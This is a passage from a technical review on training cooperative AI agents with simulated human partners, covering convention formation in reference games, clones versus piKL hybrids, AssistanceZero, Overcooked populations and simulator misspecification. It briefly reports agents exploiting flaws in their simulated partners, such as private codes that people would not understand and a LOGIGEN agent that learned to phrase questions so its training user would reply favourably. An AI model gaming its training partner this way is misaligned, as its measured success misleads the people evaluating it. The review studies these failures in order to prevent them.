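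2. In each round, let both players act on what they know so far. Then show the partner only the feedback that a real person would get.
3. Store the target, the message and the choice in the partner's memory, and update the partner's beliefs by Bayes' rule. There is no separate learning rate to set, because the strength of the prior determines it: the first use of "martini" moves the flexible listener by 0.10 and the stubborn one by 0.01.
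4. Reduce the weight of older rounds.
5. Train the agent on the reward for the whole game. In the example, "martini" earns less than a full description in each of the first three rounds, so an agent that maximised each round separately would never introduce it.
6. At the end of the game, delete the partner's beliefs about this agent and clear the agent's record of the game, but keep its weights. In some games, bring in a new partner halfway through. Otherwise the agent may never learn to return to full descriptions with a stranger.

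A designer needs to estimate the forgetting parameter β from people's behaviour in the task, because forgetting alone can reverse what the agent should learn. Hawkins and colleagues discount a round that lies τ rounds back by β^τ, with β = 0.8 in most of their simulations. They print this as a factor multiplying each probability, but such a factor would cancel out of Bayes' rule, so a program has to use it as an exponent. The evidence from all past rounds then counts for at most 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds. As a result, the flexible listener's belief in "martini" can't rise above 0.78, and the stubborn listener's can't rise above 0.56. Over ten rounds with the flexible listener, the agent earns 6.9 points by using the new word, compared with 7.3 without forgetting. It would now earn more by using full descriptions.

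The partner's preferences stay fixed in this procedure, although a real person may still be working out what they want.

### The danger of a private code

Resetting the partner stops a code from building up over thousands of games, but the pair can still invent one within a single game. Some of this is desirable, since "martini" is a private code too, but the simulated partner should not accept codes that a person would reject. In the simplest simulation by Hawkins and colleagues, both players begin with no idea what the words mean, and they settle on whichever mapping the first few rounds happen to favour. A partner with expectations that weak would learn to call the blue square "green" as readily as "blue", so an agent trained with it has no incentive to prefer words that people would find natural. The penalties and frozen listeners used against language drift still help, but the partner's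 starting expectations also have to come from people.

An adaptive listener can learn an agent's odd habits, and success in the game then can't reveal them. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) compares two populations of ten agents that developed a code for pictures of faces. In one, every agent both spoke and listened, while in the other, half only spoke and half only listened. Both populations trained until 95% of messages succeeded. A measure of how far the agents shared one language then stood at 74% in the first population and 16% in the second, where each listener had learned a different code for each speaker. Having the agent and its partner swap roles during training should make odd habits harder to hide, because the agent then has to understand the words it uses.

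The held-out listener used to detect drift should see the same history as the training partner. People's own late messages often mean nothing to outsiders who missed the earlier rounds, so a newcomer's failure to understand "martini" isn't evidence of drift. If the simulated partner understands a message but people who have read the earlier rounds don't, the pair has a code that people would not have learned.

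### Separating the task from the partner

Before large language models could read a whole game as context, researchers tried to build the distinction between general and partner-specific knowledge into the agent itself. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, divided the agent's network into one module for the rules of the task and one for each partner's conventions. The agent's policy with partner i is

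πᵢ(a | s) ∝ g_task(a | s) · gᵢ(a | z)

where z is a summary of the situation that the task module passes on.

Suppose two players score when they pull the same good lever. If two levers are good, the task module gives each a probability of 0.5, and a partner module that favours the left one by 9 to 1 raises its probability to 0.9. If only one lever is good, the task module might give it 0.99, and a partner module that favours a bad lever by 3 to 1 lowers that only to 0.97. To make the modules divide the work this way, Shih and colleagues added a training penalty that pulls the task module towards the average of the agent's best responses to all its partners. With a new partner, the agent keeps the task module and starts a fresh partner module. With a new task and familiar partners, it keeps the partner modules and retrains the task module with some of those partners. It can then use the retrained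 module with the other partners without further practice.

The second use assumes that people carry conventions from one task to another. Shih and colleagues tested this with 23 pairs of people, who had five tries at a lever task and then moved to a new one. Pairs coordinated much better on their first try at the new task if the two good levers were the same as before. The agents played only with artificial partners, in the lever task, a block-placing game and a one-colour version of Hanabi, and generally adapted faster than agents without the penalty. Some of the lever partners copied choices from the human study, but no partner changed its convention in response to the agent. The method therefore prepares an agent to learn a person's habits, but not to play with a person who is learning the agent's habits at the same time.

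### Learning short messages from simulated games

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker in simulated repeated games and then tested it with people. Both players were versions of Gemma-3-12B, a model that handles images and text. Each simulated game used four images and ran for 20 rounds, so that every image was the target five times. In each round:

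1. The speaker read the history of the game and wrote four candidate descriptions of the target.
2. The listener read the same history and guessed an image for each candidate.
3. The program marked the shortest successful candidate as better than every candidate that was longer or had failed.
4. One candidate, chosen at random, became part of the history.

The researchers then trained the speaker on these comparisons. Reusing earlier words helps the speaker because a short message is more likely to succeed with a listener who has seen the longer version, though the comparisons don't reward reuse itself.

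The listener is a neural model with no explicit beliefs about the speaker's lexicon. The team trained it on 250 artificial games built from ordinary captions and didn't update it afterwards, so it adapts only by reading the history. To stop it from simply matching a familiar description to a familiar label, they showed it the images a second time in a new order before each guess.

People then played the listener in 126 games with photographs and 120 with tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple shapes. With photographs, the trained speaker's messages became 41% shorter over the game and success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. On the last repetition, people responded faster to this speaker than to the comparison models. In questionnaires, they showed no clear preference in the photograph games but preferred the trained speaker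 to the untrained one in the tangram games.

Tests of two other speakers show that both parts of the comparison, success and brevity, matter. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate with people, but its messages were longer and grew another 7% during the game without becoming more successful. The team tested a speaker trained only for brevity on model listeners but not on people, and the listeners' accuracy fell almost to chance in the photograph games.

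Because each comparison is between messages for the same round, this speaker learns to trim descriptions that already work. Unlike the agent in the "martini" example, it has no incentive to introduce a name that will fail at first but help in later rounds. It is probably also less likely than that agent to impose its words on a listener who resists them.

In the same study, 9 of 30 human speakers in the photograph games and 6 of 12 in the tangram games kept changing their wording instead of settling on short, consistent descriptions. A listening agent trained only with simulated speakers that shorten their descriptions would be unprepared for such people.

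### When neither side adapts to the other

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) got a much less encouraging result in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, where they prompted GPT-5 but did not train it. Pairs played 50 rounds with ten tangrams and swapped roles after every round. In the first experiment, GPT-5 received the same instructions as the human players, and the researchers analysed data from 109 people.

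| Pair | Accuracy, first ten rounds | Accuracy, last ten rounds | Words per description, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 at the end |

The GPT-5 pairs learned to interpret each other's descriptions, but those descriptions did not become brief. They mostly described shapes and angles, while people used comparisons such as "the ice skater". When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to reuse its last description if that description had worked than if it had failed.

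For a second experiment, Jones and colleagues wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to use comparisons and shorten its descriptions as the game went on. They refined the prompt in games between two copies of GPT-5 until the messages looked human. In those games, accuracy was high and the descriptions were short and consistent. When GPT-5 played with people, its messages were as long as those in human pairs, and it now reused descriptions that had worked. Accuracy improved slightly over the original prompt (p = .04) but stayed far below that of human pairs. Refining the prompt in games between copies had fixed the visible differences from human messages but left most of the failure with human partners.

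Short messages are weak evidence of adaptation. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), pairs of identical models matched pictures of baskets over five rounds. GPT-5.5 used about 710 words a round when told to be informative but concise, and 76% fewer when explicitly told to shorten its descriptions. A designer who prompts a language model to play an adapting person can therefore largely control how message length changes over the rounds through the prompt alone.

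### Why the two results differ

The most obvious difference is that the Gemma speaker had learned from thousands of comparisons which short messages a listener would understand, whereas GPT-5 was only told to be brief. The Gemma speaker also never had to interpret a person's words, while GPT-5 was the listener in half the rounds.

An untrained model can struggle as the speaker, though. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the roles fixed for four rounds of a basket-matching task. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round, partly because the model sometimes described them in the wrong order. When the person described and GPT-5.2 matched, accuracy started lower than in any other kind of pair and did not improve. Restricting the Gemma model to speaking therefore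 can't by itself explain its success.

The players' starting expectations probably also matter. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues' method needs no recordings of people forming conventions, but before the simulated games the team had trained the vision part of their tangram speaker on descriptions written by people, so it started with human ways of seeing the figures. GPT-5 had no such training. In the hierarchical model's terms, two copies of GPT-5 share a Θ, as do two people, but a mixed pair starts with two different ones and has to reconcile them within 50 rounds. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest that partners need a shared way of interpreting the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions. Zeng, Li and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 generally did worse when paired with Gemini or Claude than with a copy of itself, though they ran at most two games for each combination.

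The Gemma speaker's listeners also had an easier choice, because a random guess is right 25% of the time with four images and 10% with ten. The 27% rise in success measures how much a pair improved, not how close it came to the 93% that human pairs reached. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the Gemma speaker ten tangrams and making it listen in every other round, once with the training on human descriptions and once without.

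## Choosing between a cognitive model and a model fitted to human data

Hawkins and colleagues built a theory of how people adapt into their simulated partner, while the Gemma listener learned to adapt from example games. For most joint tasks, designers can similarly choose to write a cognitive model, clone recorded human behaviour, combine recordings with planning, or train a population of artificial agents without human data.

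| Source of partners | Human data needed | In unfamiliar situations | Differences among people | Finding faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive model | None, or enough to set a few parameters | Sensible wherever the theory applies | Whatever the parameters can express | Easiest, because researchers can check each parameter against measurements |
| Clone | Many recordings of the same task | Unreliable; may get stuck | Only the people in the recordings, often blended together | Hard, because single weights have no meaning |
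| Hybrid | Fewer recordings, plus a known reward | Better than a clone, because planning fills some gaps | The people in the recordings, with adjustable skill | Easier than for a clone, because the designer can test the parts separately |
| Artificial population | None, but a known reward | Good if training included similar situations | Wide, but perhaps not in the ways that people differ | Hard, because there is no human behaviour to compare with |

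### Building a house without seeing the plan

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compares the first three sources in a task based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Only the person can see the blueprint of the finished house, and the two cannot talk. At each step, a player can do nothing, move, place a block or break one. There are over 20,000 possible actions, but only a few are available at any moment. The pair earns a point for each correct change to the structure and loses one for each incorrect change.

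The houses come from a collection that people built in Minecraft, and the researchers kept some for testing. Over 10⁴⁰⁰ goals are possible, so the assistant can't list them and rule them out one by one, as CLIPS does in its puzzles. Instead, a neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each cell. It also predicts the person's next action, and the assistant uses both predictions in a tree search to choose its own action. Some help, such as digging out a foundation the person has outlined, requires little knowledge of the goal.

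The assistant learns by practising with a simulated builder. When the builder was a clone, the assistant built 27% of the house, and the builder had to place or break 158 blocks instead of 200. The best assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, built only 7%.

### Eight simulated builders

The team made eight simulated builders to find out which was best to train with. Two learned to build houses alone through reinforcement learning, without human data. One used PPO with a bonus for varied behaviour, which approximates noisy rationality, and the other used AlphaZero. Three were clones trained on 18 recordings of five people. The person built alone in half of the recordings and had help from an experienced player in the other half. One clone learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from both. The last three builders were hybrids, each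 based on one of the clones and using a method called piKL.

The table shows the clone and the hybrid that used all 18 recordings. Prediction error is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the action the person took.

| Builder | Error, person alone | Error, person with helper | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
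| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

An error of 1.89 means that the clone typically gave the person's action a probability of about 15%, compared with 14% for piKL and 0.1% for AlphaZero. A model that gave all 20,000 actions the same probability would have an error of about 9.9. The PPO builder's error was even higher because it gave high probability to actions that people did not take.

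Both reward-maximising builders had almost finished the house when people were less than halfway through. The clone predicted people best but built much more slowly than they did. The hybrid predicted people nearly as well as the clone and built at close to human speed.

This result isn't evidence against cognitive models in general, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a builder with human cognitive limits. The PPO and AlphaZero builders react instantly, forget nothing and never misread the blueprint. Limits like those Simmons and colleagues gave their pilots would at least slow these builders down.

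### How small errors add up

A clone can predict each action well and still build slowly because the two tests put it in different situations. Researchers measure prediction error in situations that real people reached, but a clone building a house has to continue from its own mistakes. This leads to compounding error. One misplaced block creates a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings, where the clone is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the recordings.

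Suppose a clone makes a mistake in 1% of familiar situations and never recovers. Over 100 steps, it will spend an average of 37 steps off course. A person who makes mistakes just as often but corrects each one at the next step will average only one.

Training an agent with the clone makes this worse. As *Optimal Behavior Prior* explains, a learning agent explores situations that two people playing together would rarely reach, and the clone's training data has no recordings of those situations.

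### Search guided by a clone

piKL reduces these mistakes by making the clone look ahead. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed it for games including chess, Go and Diplomacy. The method looks for the policy with the highest expected reward after subtracting a KL penalty for leaving the clone, like the penalty that designers use against language drift. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the solution in the simplest case is

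P(a | s) ∝ clone(a | s) · exp( Q(s, a) / λ )

This is noisy rationality with β = 1/λ, except that each action starts with the clone's probability instead of an equal weight.

Suppose the clone waits 60% of the time, places the right block 30% of the time and places a wrong one 10% of the time, and these actions are worth 0, 1 and −1. With λ = 1, the probabilities become 41%, 56% and 3%. The builder still waits often, as people do, but it rarely places a wrong block. With λ = 0.2, it places the right block 99% of the time, so it waits much less often than people do.

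The Minecraft builder makes a similar trade-off through tree search, with a search setting in place of λ. Laidlaw and colleagues tried values of 10, 30 and 50. Raising the setting from 10 to 50 lowered the prediction error for solo building from 2.28 to 1.91, but it also reduced the share of the house finished in five minutes from 60% to 36%. They chose 30 partly because it matched people's speed, so the close match in the table is not an independent test of the model.

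The builder also plans as if the assistant will do nothing. A person might start a wall and leave the assistant to finish it, but this builder would do so only if the clone had learned that behavior from the recordings.

A designer can vary λ to create partners of different skill. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, a 2022 paper about Hanabi, did this while basing every partner on the same clone, so they all kept human conventions. Human experts did better with the paper's agent than with a best response to an ordinary clone. This is evidence for the hybrid, but the partner model may explain only part of the improvement, because the agent also searched ahead during play and was penalised in training for departing from human behaviour.

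### What people thought of the assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of their eight builders and tested it with all the others, for 100 games per pair. The assistants trained with piKL builders did best overall, in both the share of the house completed and the number of actions saved for the builder. Those trained with PPO and AlphaZero builders did worst. However, six of the eight test builders came from the same 18 recordings, which favoured assistants trained with clones and hybrids.

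The team then tested the assistant trained with the piKL builder (see the table) with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human player. The imitation-trained assistant had first learned to predict a clone's actions without seeing the blueprint, then to copy the human helper in the recordings.

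People rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than when working alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections, such as when it removed similar blocks after a person broke one or two wrong ones.

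The study shows that an agent can learn to help real people by practising with a simulated builder. It does not show how the builders rank, because people tested only the assistant trained with the hybrid. The imitation-trained assistant does not help compare them, since it was trained by an entirely different method. A fair comparison would give people several assistants trained by the same algorithm, each with a different builder.

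### The dispute over human data in Overcooked

More trials with people have been run in Overcooked, where researchers disagree about whether training partners need human data. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues' agent, trained with a clone of human players, beat self-play. Two years later, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* reported better results from fictitious co-play, which uses only artificial partners made without human data.

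The researchers trained 32 agents by self-play and saved each one at three stages: untrained, at half its final reward, and fully trained. The agent that would play with people then practised with all 96 versions, which varied in conventions from agent to agent and in skill from stage to stage. With a clone as the test partner, this agent delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 when the two earlier stages were left out of its training.

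In a trial with 114 people, pairs delivered more soups with this agent than with one trained with a clone (p < .001), and people preferred it. It also used the two cooking pots about as evenly as people did, while the other agents used one pot much more than the other.

However, the clone was trained on very little data. The team recorded five games per kitchen and used only half of this data for the training clone, which comes to 3,000 steps, or ten minutes at the speed of the trial. The 2019 clones had about three times as much. The trial shows that a varied population can beat a clone made from a few minutes of play, but more human data, or better use of it, might have changed the result.

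*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* revisited the question in 2024 with a method called GAMMA. A neural network learns from recorded games to summarise a player's style in 16 numbers and to play in the style those numbers describe, so new numbers produce a new partner. The recordings can come from artificial agents, people or both. To make the partners more like people, the researchers averaged the 16 numbers across human games, drew new partners from around that average, and trained the network further on human games.

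They tested the agents with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a new kitchen, Multi-Strategy Counter, where players can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. Besides fictitious co-play, they included two populations with extra incentives for variety. MEP rewards agents for behaving differently from one another, and CoMeDi favours agents whose conventions don't work together.

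| Training partners | Human data? | Score with people, Counter Circuit | Score with people, Multi-Strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | No | 26 | 34 |
| CoMeDi | No | 57 | 27 |
| MEP | No | 76 | 64 |
| Clone | Yes | 54 | 85 |
| GAMMA, based on MEP | No | 81 | 88 |
| GAMMA, based on MEP and human games | Yes | 91 | 93 |

In the new kitchen, the clone was a better training partner than any of the three original populations. The researchers concluded that human data help most in complex kitchens, but their evidence comes from only one such kitchen. In Counter Circuit, the agent trained with the clone scored 23 points less than the one trained with MEP. In the new kitchen, GAMMA without human data did about as well as the clone. Adding human games raised GAMMA's score by 10 points in Counter Circuit and by 5 in the new kitchen, but the second gain is little larger than its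 standard error. The best agent's lead over the clone-trained one in the new kitchen was not significant either (p = .43).

CoMeDi's low score shows how a population can miss an entire strategy. When one partner makes onion soup and another makes tomato soup, they can ruin the dish irreversibly, and CoMeDi avoids combining such agents. Its population never learned to use tomatoes, and generating more partners from that population did not fix this. Recordings of human play can supply the missing strategy if the people recorded made both soups.

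*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tries to get more from artificial partners by concentrating on those the agent handles badly. Its method, GOAT, searches GAMMA's 16 numbers for a partner that scores much better with a copy of itself than with the agent. The difference between the two scores estimates regret. When the search looked only for the lowest score, it found partners such as one that stood still in a corner. The network that generates the partners stays frozen, so the search can't train them to sabotage the game.

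In a trial with 40 people, GOAT scored 38% more than the previous best method in Multi-Strategy Counter. In Counter Circuit, it had no significant advantage over MEP or GAMMA. In both kitchens, it beat the agent trained with a clone, although GOAT used no human data. The trial included only the version of GAMMA trained without human data, so it can't show whether human games would still have helped.

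The size of the gain is also less certain than the statistics suggest. One reported p-value is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is not credible when each person played only one game with each agent. The test probably treated many measurements from the same game as independent.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues extended the competition to unfamiliar kitchens. Their method, CECP, trains a small population by self-play in many computer-generated kitchens and saves copies of each agent at several stages of training. It then trains the final agent with these saved copies as partners, again in many kitchens. The final agent also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move.

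In a trial with 73 people, CECP scored highest in both test kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. It had not trained in either one, while four of the five agents it was compared with had trained in them. The fifth had trained by self-play in many kitchens. In a simpler game, two players must meet at the same goal. When both the partner and the goal locations were new, self-play across many environments scored only about half as much as CECP, so training in varied environments did not replace training with varied partners.

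However, CECP's partners scored 0.30 on a measure of how differently the agents in a population act in the same situation, compared with 0.31 for fictitious co-play and 0.43 for CoMeDi. More variety among partners therefore can't explain CECP's lead over the older populations. Practice in many kitchens and the prediction task are more likely reasons, and removing the prediction task lowered the agent's cross-play score.

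None of the six agents in this trial had trained on human data. Agents trained with the newest artificial populations have beaten agents trained with clones of human players made from a few games, but these trials included no agents trained with a good hybrid.

### Making a few recordings go further

An ordinary clone starts with random weights, so it has to learn from recordings of people both how to cook and how people cook. *Optimal Behavior Prior* removes the first task by starting the clone with the weights of an agent trained by self-play on kitchens drawn from about 10¹³ possible layouts. The paper's rationale is that people act more like experts than like random players, so the clone needs to learn from the recordings only how people differ from experts.

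These experiments used a simulated person, which played one game in each of 40 kitchens, and the clones learned from half of those games. In five new kitchens, the ordinary clone delivered no soup, while the clone with the expert start came much closer to the simulated person's score. Agents trained with expert-start clones also worked best with the simulated person in almost every test kitchen, though sometimes by a small margin. The method is simpler to use than piKL because the finished clone doesn't have to search before each move, but these results don't show how well it works with people.

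The two clones had almost the same prediction error despite playing so differently. The simulated person waited on about 55% of steps, and the ordinary clone had reduced its error mainly by predicting that they would wait. A model that gives waiting a probability of 55% and divides the rest equally among the other five actions would have an error of 1.41, compared with 1.79 for random guessing, even though it contains no information about cooking. A designer should therefore test a clone in whole games as well as measure how well it predicts single moves. A humanlike score isn't enough either, since a clone could reach it by repeating memorised games.

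### Large models of human choice

Data from other tasks can also help when recordings are scarce. Binz and colleagues used such data on a large scale for Centaur (2025), a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments that the team had rewritten as text.

Critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism behind it, and that it would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, even data that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's answers can't show whether a system reaches them as people do. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes that Centaur is general across domains.

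A training partner doesn't need to think like a person as long as it behaves like one in the situations the agent creates. But without a known mechanism, the designer has less to go on when predicting how Centaur would behave in a new task or deciding what to repair. Centaur's success in the experiments also may not carry over to joint tasks. In the four-armed bandit problem, for example, a person repeatedly chooses among four options with uncertain rewards, and no partner reacts to those choices. Predicting them accurately is therefore little evidence that Centaur can predict how someone would respond to an agent's mistakes.

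Speed would also be a problem. At 100 choices a second, a large language model would need almost a year to partner CECP's final agent through its 3 billion training steps. A designer could record the model playing fewer games and train a fast clone on them, but the clone would add its own compounding errors. To find out whether Centaur is a useful training partner, researchers would have to train one agent with it and another with an ordinary clone, then test both with people.

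### How to choose

The best choice depends on how much human data the designer has, how different the agent's future situations will be, and how much harm a mistake could do. The following procedure takes them in that order:

1. Before building a partner, set aside recordings of some people for testing. If there are only a few minutes of play, use all of it for testing and train with partners that need no recordings.
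2. If there is no human data for training but the reward is known, start with an artificial population. Add a cognitive model if a known human limit affects the task, such as slow reactions or poor memory. If the agent has to use language, include a partner that knows what words mean to people, since a purely artificial population would invent its own code.
3. With a few hours of recordings, use a hybrid instead of a plain clone. Eighteen recorded building sessions were enough for a piKL builder that trained a useful assistant. If search is too slow, start the clone from an expert agent's weights.
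4. With thousands of recorded games of the same task, try a clone first, but compare its scores in complete games with people's. If it does worse, add search or further reinforcement learning that keeps it close to the recordings. Hanabi partners made in the second way averaged about 23 out of 25 points in two-player games, although *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* notes that only direct play with people can fully validate them.
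5. If the agent will work in new kitchens or homes, train it and its partners in many different ones. Prefer partners that can plan, because a clone has nothing to copy in a place where nobody made recordings.
6. If mistakes are cheap, choose the partner whose agents score best on average with test partners of other kinds, and correct faults as people report them. If a mistake could injure someone, include a cognitive model even when a hybrid predicts people better. The designer can then slow its reactions or shorten its memory step by step to find the point at which the agent becomes unsafe.
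7. Match the number of people in the final trial to the cost of a mistake. If a fault affects one person in 20, a trial with 16 people has only a 56% chance of including anyone affected. A 95% chance requires 59 people, and the trial must also put them in the situation where the fault appears.

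## How errors in the simulated partner bias the agent

Any simulated partner will differ from real people, either because the designer set a parameter wrongly or because no setting reproduces what people do. Researchers call both kinds of error misspecification. Some of these errors are harmless, but others lead the agent to learn habits that fail with people.

### One doorway, three errors

Suppose the agent and its partner reach a narrow doorway at the same moment. If the agent waits, the pair earns 6 points. If it goes, the pair earns 10 points when the partner yields and nothing otherwise. If the partner yields with probability p, going earns 10p points on average, so it beats waiting only when p is above 0.6.

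| p in training | p for people | What the agent learns | Score in training | Score with people | Cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | Go | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | Wait | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | Go | 9 | 7 | 0 |

An agent trained with the overly obliging partner scores 9 points in training but 5 with the real partner, when waiting would have earned 6. An agent trained with the overly stubborn partner is too cautious and loses 3 points. When the simulated and real partners' probabilities are both above 0.6, the training score is wrong but the agent still makes the right choice.

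The transfer gap (the agent's score with simulated partners minus its score with people) is a poor measure of this damage. The gap is 4 points when the wrong choice lowers the score by 1 point, and zero when it lowers the score by 3. The designer's error also stays hidden with the cautious agent, because the agent never goes and its results therefore never show that people would have yielded.

*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) treats two models of a person as equivalent if the agent's best policy is the same for both, so an error in the model is harmless if it leaves that policy unchanged. The agent in the paper coaches people through tedious work such as physiotherapy exercises, and its simple model of a patient tracks only progress along a line. The best coaching policy for this patient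 divides the line into up to three stretches. Far from recovery, no intervention is worthwhile. In the middle stretch, an intervention is worthwhile, and in the final stretch the patient carries on unaided. The researchers proved that for any more complicated patient whose best coaching policy has this shape, some version of the simple model can take the patient's place without making the coaching worse.

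### How large the loss can be

A small error can't lose the agent many points in a single decision. If p is 0.59 in training and 0.61 for people, the agent makes the wrong choice but loses only 0.1 points. But small errors can add up over many steps.

Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the simulated partner ĥ and real people h in any situation. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any set of actions, so it is 0.4 between partners who yield 90% and 50% of the time. Suppose a game has T steps and each step is worth between 0 and 1 point. The following argument limits the loss:

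1. Imagine the same agent playing one game with ĥ and one with a person, with the random draws matched so that the two partners act alike as often as possible. At each step, the chance that they act differently for the first time is at most ε. The chance that the games have diverged by step t is therefore at most tε.
2. Until the games diverge, they earn the same points. Afterwards they can differ by at most 1 point a step. For any agent, the difference in expected total score is therefore at most ε(1 + 2 + … + T), which equals εT(T + 1)/2.
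3. Let π̂ be the best policy with ĥ and π* the best policy with people. At worst, the simulation overrates π̂ by εT(T + 1)/2 and underrates π* by the same amount. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π* in simulation,

J(π*, h) − J(π̂, h) ≤ εT(T + 1)

where J is again the expected total reward. Results of this type are known as simulation lemmas.

In a 400-step game with ε = 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 1,604 points, but the agent can lose at most 400. The bound is useful only when ε is below about 0.0025.

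The bound is loose because it allows for one unexpected action ruining the rest of the game. In most joint tasks, people recover. For example, a collision in a corridor delays them by a few steps. If the pair always returns to where it would have been within k steps, the same argument gives a limit of 2εkT, or 40 points in this game when k = 5. The bound also sets ε to the model's error in the situation where it is least accurate, even if the agent never reaches that situation, and it includes errors that don't change the best policy.

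### Why training finds the model's mistakes

Training selects the policy that scores highest in simulation, and a policy can score high because it is good or because errors in the partner model raise its score. A designer therefore can't assume that the agent will avoid the situations where the model is least accurate.

Suppose 100 policies would all earn 5 points with people, and the simulation misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking policy will then score about 7.5 on average in simulation, and with 10,000 policies it will score about 8.9. The gain over 5 is all error, and it grows with the number of policies searched. Real policies resemble one another and share errors, so the exact figures will differ, but searching more policies will still inflate the best score more. Training discards policies that look worse than they are, so those errors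 don't offset the overestimates.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that average predictive accuracy is the wrong target for a simulator, because a simulator can be right 99% of the time and still fail on one crucial transition that an agent learns to visit repeatedly. They instead treat building a simulator as a game in which one player searches for the policy whose simulated score is furthest from its real score, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that gap. The first player's search is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's error at each step.

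In continuous control tasks with no human partner, the method cut prediction error in the situations that mattered most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in simulation came close to the best real performance. With human partners, each round of the search would need volunteers to play with an agent that seeks out the model's errors, so designers could run far fewer rounds.

The speaking agents that drifted into nonsense exploited a listener's errors in this way. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that carry out tasks for a user played by a language model. The researchers trained one agent with a user whose replies varied little and another with a user whose replies were much more random. The first agent's reward rose faster and stayed higher, but when they tested it with other models playing the user, they found that its competence had declined. It had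 apparently learned to phrase questions so that the user it trained with would reply favourably.

### What each kind of error teaches

The harm to the agent depends on both how the simulated partner differs from people and how much it differs. The evidence for the following six errors varies a great deal.

| Error in the simulated partner | Habit the agent tends to learn | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
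| Too rational | Takes slips for deliberate choices and relies on people not to make them | Simulated people, inferring goals |
| Too noisy | Plays safe and learns little from what people do | Mostly reasoning |
| Too cooperative | Is unprepared for vague, impatient or uncooperative people | Trials with people |
| Too flexible | Holds to its own convention and waits for people to follow | Reasoning |
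| Missing goals or actions | Explains what people do by the wrong goal | Trial with people, inferring goals |
| Wrong depth of reasoning | Reads too much or too little into people's choices | Proof, and data from people, inferring goals |

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest comparison of too much and too little rationality. A program watched a simulated person move around a grid with rewards in seven squares, inferred the rewards and planned its own route. The table shows what share of the possible reward that route earned.

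| Person in the simulation | Program assumes perfect planning | Program assumes noisy rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 87.3% | 73.9% |
| Is noisily rational | 8.5% | 90.7% |

A program that assumes a person plans perfectly has to attribute every slip to a reward that doesn't exist, while one that assumes the person is noisy only infers less than it could. Assuming perfect planning isn't always more harmful, however. When the noisy person also overestimated the risk of slipping, a program that assumed perfect planning still earned 86.7%.

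These results concern inferring goals, and in coordination the opposite error can be worse. In the doorway case, the loss from expecting too little of the partner was three times the loss from expecting too much. Which error is worse depends on the payoffs, so there is no basis for preferring cautious or noisy partners in general. An inference error also harms coordination only if it changes what the agent does. The helper that fetched plates needed to be 90% sure of the goal before acting, so overconfidence made no difference until it pushed the helper's confidence past 90%.

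The entry for excess flexibility is based on reasoning like the "martini" example. No experiment appears to have isolated this error by training otherwise identical agents with simulated partners that differ in flexibility and then testing the agents with people.

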